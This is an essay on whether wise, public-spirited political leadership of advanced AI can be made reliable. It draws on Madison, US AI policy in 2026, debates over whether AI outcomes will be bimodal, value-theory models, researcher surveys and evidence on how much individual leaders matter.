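# Can good political leadership of advanced AI be made reliable?

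## What enlightened leadership means and when it counts as reliable

Enlightened leadership is government by people who judge well and aim at the common good. Political thinkers have long disagreed about whether a country can arrange to have it or can only hope for it. Plato wanted philosophers to rule. But James Madison, one of the chief framers of the US Constitution, warned in *The Federalist 10* (1787) that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." The question arises again with advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, with effects at least as large as the industrial revolution's. On one view, the technology will probably turn out either very well or very badly, so much may depend on who holds office while companies are building it.

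Madison wrote about faction, by which he meant a group of citizens whose shared passion or interest sets them against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. He argued that a government could remove the causes of faction only by abolishing liberty, which he called worse than the disease, or by giving everybody the same opinions, which he called impracticable. It therefore had to control the effects. Madison did not think a government could rely on wise rulers to settle the clashing interests fairly, because sometimes there will be none. Even wise rulers would have to appeal to "indirect and remote considerations", which seldom win against what a party can gain at once by ignoring them.

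It is easy to read this as advice to give up on good rulers and trust to machinery, but Madison went on to argue that elections can pass public opinion through a body of wise representatives. He admitted that the effect may also be "inverted", when schemers win votes by intrigue or corruption and then betray the voters. A large republic had the better odds, he thought, partly for an arithmetical reason. A legislature cannot grow in step with the population without becoming a mob, so a large country has more people to choose from for each seat, and if the share of fit people is the same, the choice is wider. (This counts the fit people in the country, and not those willing to stand.)

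Three months later, *The Federalist 57* (1788), which Madison and Alexander Hamilton both claimed but scholars generally attribute to Madison, stated the aim more fully. It held that a constitution should first obtain rulers with the wisdom to see the common good and the virtue to pursue it, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous in office. The warning in the earlier essay adds the task of getting through periods when both the selection of rulers and the precautions have failed. The philosopher Karl Popper later treated that task as the main one.

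### Five qualities

Enlightened leadership (good leadership, for short) is government by people who form accurate beliefs, aim at the general good, weigh the long term, restrain their own power and can carry out decisions. The first two are Madison's wisdom and virtue, and the third covers what he called "remote considerations". The list includes restraint because office can corrupt people who were decent when they entered it, and the ability to carry out decisions because excellent judgement achieves little if nobody acts on it.

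Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), three researchers then at Oxford, discussed what accurate beliefs would involve in the case of AI. Their paper, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, is about what governments would need if machines far surpassed human abilities. They emphasized wisdom, "the ability to reliably get the most important things at least approximately right". It includes holding beliefs with the right degree of confidence and being able to drop a mistaken plan, even on fundamental matters. They also wanted technical understanding. Advisers can supply some of it, but somebody has to pick the right advisers and follow their advice, and a leader who doesn't understand how AI works will struggle to judge between experts who contradict each other.

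A leader may have one of these qualities without the others. The economists Caselli and Morelli treat competence and honesty in politicians as distinct and possibly uncorrelated. The value of competence also depends on a leader's aims, since a very able ruler with bad aims will usually do more harm than an incompetent one with the same aims. So it is fair to ask, as the economist Geoffrey Brennan did, whether selecting for competence makes sense before solving the problem of motivation.

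None of the five is a policy. Economists who study politicians make a similar separation. Dal Bó and Finan (2018), in *Progress and Perspectives in the Study of Political Selection*, distinguish a politician's ideology from "valence", the traits that voters value whatever their ideology, such as competence, integrity and charisma. (Charisma is not among the five. It wins votes, and may help a leader get things done, but it is no guide to the rest.)

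So people who want AI development to go faster and people who want it to go slower can both accept the definition, since both want a leader who has the facts about AI right and both believe the facts are on their side. Bostrom and colleagues aimed for the same kind of neutrality. They asked in which direction the arrival of superintelligent machines should move people's views, whatever those views are now, instead of defending an ideology. For example, somebody who gives economic equality a weight *X* today should perhaps give it a different weight, *f*(*X*), in those circumstances, and they hoped that one simple *f* would serve for many starting points. Their aims include both rapid progress and safety, along with either quick decisions or the capacity to slow development until slower institutions can cope.

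The neutrality has limits. "The general good" doesn't specify whose good counts, and people who agree that a leader should weigh the long term may still disagree about how long a delay in medical progress is acceptable for a given reduction in risk.

People will also dispute which leaders count as enlightened. President Donald Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21, 2026 under which AI developers could voluntarily show the government their most powerful models before release, but he called off the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) described an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. Trump's own reason was that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. On June 2 he signed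 a nearly identical order. The main difference was a review window of 30 days instead of 90, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*.

People who fear losing to China may see a president who rejected a hasty draft and got it fixed within two weeks, while people who fear the technology may see one who gave in to the industry the order was meant to monitor. Both groups apply the same five tests, but they disagree about whether the United States would have lost its lead because of 90 days of voluntary review. They also disagree about the president's motive, which is harder to judge because the White House never released the May draft. The camps also overlap. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, noted that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster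 known for warning of AI catastrophe, agreed that the order's scheme was probably worse than nothing.

There is a separate dispute about restraint of power. The White House finalized its framework for testing models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the result a de facto licensing system, although the June order had ruled out mandatory licensing. There are decent reasons to keep a model's cyberattack capabilities secret, but secret rules also give officials power over companies that outsiders cannot check. It is hard to say which matters more in this case without seeing the framework.

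### Selecting, rewarding, limiting

Institutions can affect the quality of government by influencing who gets into office, what conduct is rewarded there, and how much any office-holder can do alone.

When a village sports club needs a treasurer, its members can ask around and select somebody honest who has kept books before. They can reward good conduct by having the treasurer present the accounts every spring and then voting on whether to keep them for another year. They can also limit the treasurer's power by requiring a second signature on any large payment, a rule that works the same whoever the treasurer is.

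Madison used all three levers in *The Federalist No. 57*. He argued that voters will tend to pick people with some merit. He also expected frequent elections to make members of the House think ahead to when the public will review their record. And any law the members make must also bind themselves and their friends. The best-known discussion of the limiting lever is in *The Federalist No. 51*, which proposes arranging the interior of government so that its parts keep each other in their proper places.

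The selection of political leaders long received less study than it deserved. Besley (2005), in *Political Selection*, pointed out that key personalities came to power with almost every major economic change of the past 200 years. Chance played some part in their rise, but in his view institutions influence more systematically who gets to the top. Braendle and Stutzer (2017) distinguish two channels through which institutions affect politics, and people more easily overlook selection than the other channel.

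The levers can work against each other. Suppose the club's treasurer is a thief who wants to keep the post. The spring vote gives him a reason to keep honest books, but it also means that the members cannot tell him from an honest man until the year he plans to leave. Dal Bó and Finan describe this problem in models of elections, where the prospect of re-election makes politicians behave better and so makes their character harder for voters to judge. The second signature can also do harm. If a pipe bursts on a Sunday and the other signatory is away, an honest treasurer cannot pay the plumber. Limits on power do the most harm when the leader is good and time is short, and Bostrom and colleagues expect that time may well be short in a transition to superintelligent AI.

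### Possible, likely, reliable

People who say that good leadership can be had may mean that it is possible, likely or reliable. One convincing example is enough to show that it is possible. It is likely if the chance of having it at a given moment is better than even. It is reliable if it is likely because of how the institutions work, and still likely after several changes of leader. Three good leaders in a row show that a country can have good leadership, but they may be very little evidence that it is reliable, since the country may have been lucky.

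Some invented numbers show how far apart the claims are. Suppose that a country has a good leader now, and that a good leader has a good successor 8 times in 10. Then good leadership is likely after the next change. Whether it stays likely depends on something else, namely how often a bad leader gives way to a good one. Say this happens 3 times in 10. If *p* is the chance of a good leader at one point, the chance after the next change is

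0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*).

Starting from a good leader, this gives an 80% chance of a good leader after one change, 70% after two and 65% after three, and the figure then settles towards 60%. That is modest reliability. If a bad leader can always rig the succession, the 0.3 becomes zero, and the chances over the first four changes are 80%, 64%, 51% and 41%, and keep falling towards zero. The two countries have the same chance at the first change of leader, but they differ after that because only the first can recover from a bad leader.

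A stricter standard is that every leader must be good. In both countries, the chance that the next four leaders are all good is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. To make four in a row more likely than not, each succession would have to go right about 84% of the time. Most countries don't need an unbroken run most of the time, because they can repair what a bad government did. But it matters if one bad leader could bring about a lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to leave once reached. The length of the dangerous period also matters. If the decisive choices about AI fall within a single term of office, a good leader at that moment may be nearly enough. If those choices are spread over thirty years, they would require reliably good leadership or strong limits on what bad leaders can do.

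### Who decides about AI in late 2026

Bostrom and colleagues describe advanced AI as cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. The US government's terminology has become a poor guide to the subject. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "Artificial Intelligence" (printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that exceed human abilities in all areas, so a federal press release about super intelligence may concern an ordinary chatbot.

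In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, the companies still make most of the decisions, including what to train, how to test it and when to release it. On the day of the renaming, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and others signed an entirely voluntary accord with Trump. The Free Press Journal's *‘Unites States’* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team to review the controls, outside assessments and an independent committee of the board.

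The president decides how closely the government examines AI models and what it lets companies sell abroad. Under the June order, the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models count as "covered", and developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days. The administration also licenses exports of AI chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that as of May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

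The government has little capacity of its own to check models. Its testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and by November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

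Congress could make the voluntary parts compulsory. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on November 10 would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate them and could take up to 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. From January 2027 the Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, enough to pass a law but well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto (290 and 67, if everyone votes). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) welcomes the lack of a veto-proof majority and expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards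 lighter rules. Congress can also open investigations without the president's signature, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to prepare for more of them.

State legislatures are active too, and Lau and colleagues think they may move faster than Congress. The White House wants to stop them from regulating AI development at all. Its March 2026 draft framework treats development as an interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026).

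Companies are also trying to shape the laws that would bind them. In June OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than individual companies, should make AI safety decisions, and called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributed this position to both real concern and business interest, since compulsory reviews favour large, well-funded firms.

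Anthropic went further and sent members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Madison observed in 1787 that nobody may judge his own cause, but that legislators often do, because the laws they pass settle disputes in which they have a stake. The head of an AI company who helps to draft an AI law is in the same position, and people who accept all five qualities can again disagree about whether the draft is public-spirited or self-serving.

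## Why advanced AI might turn out very well or very badly

How much it matters who makes these decisions depends partly on how much the possible results differ. If advanced AI will be moderately good under almost any government, better leaders would improve the results somewhat. The choice of leaders matters much more if the likely results are wonderful or terrible, with little in between.

A distribution is bimodal when it has two peaks. Ages at death in Victorian England were bimodal. Many people died as small children and many others in old age, so the average, around forty, was a poor guide to when anyone would die. On the bimodal view of advanced AI, the probable outcomes similarly cluster at very good and very bad. The peaks don't have to be equally high. Someone who thinks a very good future is 95% likely and extinction 5% likely holds this view, as does someone with the reverse odds.

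The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2016 that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity". Heads of AI companies describe both possibilities too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. He has also given odds of 10–25% that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the AI race by treaty.

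The blogger Lovre, a critic of the view, gives the starkest version of it in *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*. The post summarises a story told around LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. In the story, somebody builds an incredibly powerful AI. If nobody has worked out how to give it the right aims, everyone dies, and otherwise the result is roughly utopia. A forecast of the future's value then has one peak near 0% of what is possible and another near 100%. Lovre admits that this story is extremely simplified and may not be what any leading figure believes.

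A government that accepted this view would judge a policy mainly by how it changes the chance that advanced AI turns out very well. Bostrom calls this rule "maxipok", short for maximizing the probability of an OK outcome.

### The case for two peaks

Many quantities, such as adult height, cluster around a middle value because they result from many small influences that partly cancel out. Anyone who expects very good and very bad outcomes from AI to be more likely than middling ones has to explain why the influences on those outcomes won't cancel out too.

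One reason is that outcomes may reinforce themselves. A leading developer can extend its lead by using its AI to build the next one. A government that uses AI to silence its critics will meet less resistance when it goes further. Good outcomes can also reinforce themselves. Researchers can use current AI to find faults in later systems, and voters who have become richer because of AI may be more willing to pay for safety.

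Feedback alone would make outcomes more extreme only for a while. The extremes would last only if they were locked in, meaning that they became irreversible. Extinction is the clear case, since nobody would be left to undo it. Autocracy might also become permanent. Autocracies have usually ended because the ruler died or because soldiers and workers stopped obeying, and a ruler with advanced AI might not need soldiers and workers. In the invented numbers used earlier for successions, lock-in would cut the chance that a good leader succeeds a bad one from 3 in 10 to zero. A good order might also become permanent if sound institutions used AI to defend themselves, but there is less historical support for this, because every good government so far has needed constant upkeep.

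A very bad outcome from advanced AI need not be permanent, although people often assume without noticing that it would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates disasters from which humanity could recover from irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction. In the paper, disempowerment means that people lose both their influence and any means of getting it back, which could happen gradually and without any disaster. According to the paper, evidence that a harm would be severe is not enough to show that it would be permanent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". An incident in which an AI system did great damage would be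 evidence that such a loss of control could be catastrophic, but much weaker evidence that it would be irreversible.

The last part of the case is that intermediate outcomes are unstable. On the bimodal view, people can't remain only partly in control of AI systems far more capable than they are, and will either secure control or lose it. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because precarious situations can last a long time. Rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and they have neither fought a nuclear war nor disarmed.

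### An illustration with two stable ends

A small equation shows what the argument would mean for leadership. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let *x* stand for how well things are going, and let it change over time according to

d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ + *h*.

The left side is how fast *x* changes. The term *x* is the feedback, which makes things better when they are going well and worse when they are going badly. The term −*x*³ has little effect near zero but stops the movement further out. The term *h* is a steady push from outside, such as good government.

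With no push, *x* can rest at −1, 0 or +1, but only −1 and +1 are stable. The slightest nudge from 0 sends *x* to +1 if it is upwards and to −1 if it is downwards, so 0 is the dividing line between the good end and the bad one.

A small push, *h* = 0.1, barely moves the two ends, to about +1.05 and −0.95. But it moves the dividing line to about −0.1, so some starting points that used to lead to the bad end now lead to the good one. Leadership therefore matters most when the world starts near the dividing line. If the best guess for the starting point is 0, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 0.2, the push raises the chance of the good end from 50% to about 69%. If the standard deviation is 1.0, the chance rises only to about 54%, because most of the possible starting points are too far from the line for the push to make any difference. If the best guess is −0.5, with a standard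 deviation of 0.2, the chance rises from 0.6% to 2.3%.

The timing of the push also matters. Suppose that *x* starts at −0.05. With the push, *x* passes 0 after about 0.7 units of time, and the push can then stop because the feedback will keep raising *x*. But if the push starts more than about 0.7 units late, *x* will have fallen below −0.1, and the same push will be too weak to raise it again. Once *x* has settled at −1, getting it out takes a push of more than 0.38, nearly four times as strong. Lock-in in this sense is a matter of degree, because a state that is impossible for one government to leave can be only difficult for another.

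The equation was written to have two stable resting points, so it is no evidence that AI has them. It also assumes that everyone knows which direction is better. People who disagreed over Trump's June order on AI testing were in effect disagreeing about the sign of *h*.

### Reasons to expect something in between

Lovre expects the future to look more like the present, as a compromise among many parties, and gives four reasons. AI will probably grow powerful gradually, so weaker systems will already have changed the world, and on balance made it more resilient, before any system could disempower humanity for good. AI abilities are also "jagged", so a system may be a superhuman mathematician without being superhuman at much else. Getting AI to have acceptable aims may be fairly easy, which makes a very bad outcome less likely, but people probably won't use it for hugely ambitious moral projects,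 which makes a very good outcome less likely too. Trading with AIs may also be easier than people who predict doom assume.

Most of these arguments depend on how fast AI advances and how much bargaining power humans keep. Weaker AI makes society more resilient only if society has time to adapt. An AI with uneven abilities could still start the feedback loop if it excels at AI research. Trade requires each side to have something the other wants, and humans may have less and less to offer. The argument about moral ambition is harder to answer, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a good peak near 100%.

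The dispute makes a large practical difference. If Lovre is right, a better equation would be d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *h*, in which *x* drifts back towards the middle. A push of 0.1 would then move the final result by exactly 0.1, wherever the world started, and the gain would fade once the push ended. Leaders would still matter, but no single government would be decisive, and a country could recover from an occasional bad one.

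In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a different reason for expecting an outcome between the extremes. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy. That spread is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get much out of electric motors because they first had to rebuild their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology too, and they expect AI to have effects on that scale, spread over decades, with time to notice mistakes and correct them. They also oppose drastic measures, such as letting only a few organisations build advanced AI, because these would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

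This is persuasive about hospitals, courts and factories, but less so about AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research the day it is ready. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported that 26% thought AI could already help build better versions of itself with little human involvement, and another 21% expected this within two years. About 30% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 8% found it not at all plausible. Slow adoption by everybody else would not prevent that. It might even make matters worse, if a few companies had far better AI than the institutions that are supposed to check them.

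Writers of scenarios have imagined many mixed endings. In 2023 the British Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. In one of them AI disappoints almost everybody, and in another it puts many people out of work without any catastrophe. The better-known *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, has two endings. In one, AI kills everyone. In the other, humans keep control and grow rich, but a small committee holds most of the power. These scenarios are weak evidence. Authors choose endings because they are instructive, so we can learn little about how likely mixed outcomes are by counting them, and a story that stops in 2030 can't show whether a mixed outcome would have lasted.

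The peaks might also be in different places. A reader commenting on *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, an article by the political writer Richard Hanania, thinks AI will likely either kill us or not change much. An AI able to cure every disease and settle space could also destroy us, the reader argues, so few possible futures have a "merciful machine god" in them. This view is also bimodal, but it implies that good leadership would mostly mean preventing bad outcomes.

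### How the curve changes with the measure

The number of peaks depends on what "good" and "bad" mean, which we have not yet defined. According to *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a future under the control of AI, or of a small group of unelected humans, would not be good even if people were materially well off. The committee's world in *AI 2027* therefore ranks near the top by income and near the bottom by self-government.

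In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that most futures in which humanity survives would still miss most of the value it could have attained. On their scale, extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. They call a future worth more than 0.9 near-best, or a "eutopia", and one worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

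The numbers represent choices between gambles. If a future is worth less than half as much as eutopia, an even chance of eutopia or extinction is better than having that future for certain. They admit that their conclusion is hard to accept, because it implies that we should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to many futures that seem wonderful, even if those futures were guaranteed. One of their examples is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people on a restored Earth and beyond, with scientific progress and no war.

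Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single flaw may be enough to make a rich and peaceful civilisation fall far short of how good it could be, and that its inhabitants may not notice the flaw. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with grave injustices such as slavery, and it was often not obvious at the time that these were wrong. A future civilisation could likewise mistreat vast numbers of digital minds that can feel, or give them so many votes that human values disappear. It could also misunderstand what makes a life go well, or distribute the resources of space badly at the start, when nearly all that will ever be available gets claimed.

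One model treats the value of a future as the product of independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, an excellent future (the 99.9th percentile) scores 0.48. A future better than three quarters of all futures scores only 0.034, about 7% as much. Fewer than 2% of futures reach half the value of the excellent one. The distribution of values has one peak, close to zero, and a long thin tail.

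But these results come almost entirely from multiplying the factors. If the value of a future is instead the average of the same five factors, about seven in ten futures reach at least half the value of the excellent one, and values near the middle of the range are the most common. The choice between the two methods depends on whether more happiness can make up for less freedom, as averaging implies, or a life without freedom is worth almost nothing however happy it is, as multiplying implies.

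How value grows with a civilisation's size also matters. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way achieves only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A common-sense utopia would then be practically indistinguishable in value from extinction. Many people will take this as a reason to reject proportional growth and say that value levels off at some point.

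An invented example shows how the choice changes the curve. Suppose a civilisation could end up with anything from one unit of resources to ten billion, and every tenfold step is equally likely. Three people agree on these odds but value the futures differently. The first thinks value is proportional to resources. The second thinks each tenfold step adds the same amount of value. The third thinks value levels off, with *R* units worth *R*/(*R* + 100,000), so a million units give more than 90% of the maximum. The table shows how likely each person should consider a poor, middling or excellent future.

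| How value grows | Below 10% of the maximum | From 10% to 90% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Equally with each tenfold step | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Levels off | 40.5% | 19% | 40.5% |

Only the third person sees two peaks. They all agree about technology and politics, so any argument over the bimodal view may be partly about what is worth having.

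Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think that value levelling off is enough to make the easy view right. If value levels off for the universe as a whole, and the universe holds many other civilisations, then humanity's contribution is so small that value rises almost in a straight line over that range. If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, the outcome still depends on how good and bad things combine. If they are counted separately, each with its own limit, even a tiny share of resources spent on bad things can spoil the total. The easy view holds if the limit is low and bad things are subtracted from good ones before it is applied, but they consider that combination implausible. Their reasoning is careful, but it relies on extending moral intuitions to the scale of galaxies, where no one can check them.

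Their claim is about what happens if nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to aim for the best future. The sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, asks whether humanity is likely to aim well. It makes a comparison with aeroplanes, which are common even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one, because engineers aimed at flight. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at under 1% of what it might be. He raised that to nearly 10% after meeting some of the arguments in the essay, then lowered it slightly, to 5–10%.

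Forethought's essay rejects the view that even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. A surprising number of people who read early drafts of the sequel held this view, thinking that a dictator with superintelligent advisers would find out what is truly valuable and then want to bring it about. But people who start from different values and reflect in different ways may end up further apart, even if none of them makes a mistake. Powerful people may also not want to follow such reflection wherever it leads. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong.

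If this is right, steering a country past catastrophe is only part of a leader's job. A well-meaning government that hurried to make a comfortable order permanent could lose most of the good that was possible, because later generations would be unable to improve on that order. Restraining power would therefore matter even when leaders have excellent aims.

### What surveys of researchers and forecasters found

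The research group AI Impacts has been asking AI researchers about extreme outcomes since 2016. It ran its fourth and latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The team invited authors from six leading AI conferences and journals and analyzed responses from 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The main question was how probable it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

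In the often-quoted 2023 round, the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The newer answers also vary widely, with a quarter of the researchers at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

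These figures are limited evidence. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers are also two years old. But the result doesn't depend on how one question was worded. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that four differently worded questions got similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculation about the far future distracts from present harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. As Portfolio notes, a person can worry most about other things and still think, without contradiction, that extinction has a 10%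 chance.

None of this shows two peaks, because the question covers only the bad end. AI Impacts has also asked researchers a question that tests this better, which is how they would divide 100% among five long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone with a two-peaked view would put nearly everything on the two extremes. In 2016 the median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the median for extremely bad was still 5% in 2022. Those researchers took both extremes seriously, but most of them evidently gave some weight to the outcomes in between.

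More recent polls had similar results. In the Cybernews poll, 48.5% of the researchers expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. In late 2025 an MIT-led team asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over several anonymous rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the experts gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but their severity estimates were spread across the middle range as well as the worst category. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, which is a fairly low threshold.

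Two peaks in outcomes are different from two camps of experts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two such camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. If everyone were sure of either success or doom, opinion would have two peaks, but nobody would hold the bimodal view, which is that very good and very bad outcomes are both more likely than those in between. Even the peaks of opinion may come from the design of a poll, as a comment quoted in *various ai doom pathways and how likely they are* explains. Suppose a poll offers four ranges for the chance of doom: under 10%, 10–50%, 50–90% and over 90%. On the logarithmic scale of odds, the outer two ranges have no limit, so they collect everybody with a strong opinion. If views formed a single wide hump on that scale, centred on even odds with a standard deviation of 4, the four ranges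 would get about 29%, 21%, 21% and 29% of the answers, which looks like two peaks.

Forecasters also expect faster AI progress to be more dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is so rapid that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the risk is higher because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

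The same experts estimated that if AI progresses rapidly, there is about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. This somewhat supports the idea that AI could contribute to bad government, although the experts weren't asked whether such regimes would be permanent.

These estimates already depend on guesses about leadership. Another of Hanania's readers observes that some optimistic forecasters must be counting on governments to ban or curb the most dangerous AI. A government would be mistaken to treat their low estimates as a reason not to act. Leaders who put the question to an AI model may also get a false sense of agreement. When Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026, the median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Those answers probably reflect what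 people have written, including the surveys.

### The industrial revolution as a precedent

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue from history that new technology can bring prosperity but won't inevitably do so, and that higher productivity doesn't always raise everybody's wages eventually. Britain's textile factories made their owners rich, but for decades most workers gained little and worked longer hours in worse conditions. The gains spread widely only later in the nineteenth century. By then railways and other new industries had created new kinds of work, and workers had formed trade unions and won factory laws and, gradually, the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that it matters who has the power to choose how a society uses a technology.

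They also describe what can go wrong when one confident person chooses. In the 1880s Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had built the Suez Canal, persuaded investors to fund a sea-level canal through Panama, without locks. More than 20,000 people died, mostly of disease, and the company went bankrupt. De Lesseps was capable and had a record of success, but his beliefs about Panama were inaccurate, and his reputation made it easier for him to ignore the engineers who knew better.

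This history supports the claim that choices matter, but not the view that advanced AI will probably turn out either very well or very badly. The harm of Britain's bad decades could still be reversed because reformers could organise. They could do so partly because factories needed workers, which gave workers bargaining power that advanced AI might remove.

The main criticism of the book is that nobody can steer technology in the way it recommends. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to encourage inventions that make workers more useful and discourage those that merely replace them, but it is often impossible to tell in advance which an invention will do. For example, the number of bank tellers in the United States held up for decades after cash machines arrived, although the machines had seemed certain to eliminate them. The economist James Bessen showed that cash machines made branches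 cheaper to run, which led banks to open more of them. A tax on cash machines, meant to protect tellers, might not have protected any.

A defender of the book can answer that nineteenth-century reformers saw what the factories were doing to people and then changed the laws on working hours, child labour and unions, without needing to predict anything. That approach worked in Britain because reformers could undo its mistakes and had decades to do so.

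## How much individual leaders change what happens

The history of the factories suggests that political choices matter, but it doesn't show how much depends on who makes them. Perhaps any government under the same pressures would have done much the same. Tolstoy took this view in *War and Peace*, where he treated great men as little more than labels for events that no individual controls. The Scottish historian Thomas Carlyle argued instead that a few great individuals make history. If Tolstoy was right, trying to arrange for good leaders would achieve little.

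Comparing leaders' records doesn't settle how much leaders matter. If economies grow faster under long-serving presidents, the presidents may have caused the growth, or the growth may have kept them in office. American presidents are much more likely to win re-election in a boom than in a recession, and coups are rarer when the economy is doing well. So even if leaders had no effect on growth, the ones who lasted longest would tend to have the best economic records.

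To get round this, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied changes of leader caused by deaths that had nothing to do with the economy.

### Fifty-seven deaths in office

The economists Jones and Olken traced how the leaders of 130 countries left office between 1945 and 2000. Of these leaders, 105 died in office. Jones and Olken excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because an assassination may be a response to how the country is doing. That left 77 deaths from illness or accident, ranging from heart attacks to a fall from a horse, and 57 of these had good enough growth data to use. Jones and Olken also found that growth in the preceding year didn't predict these deaths.

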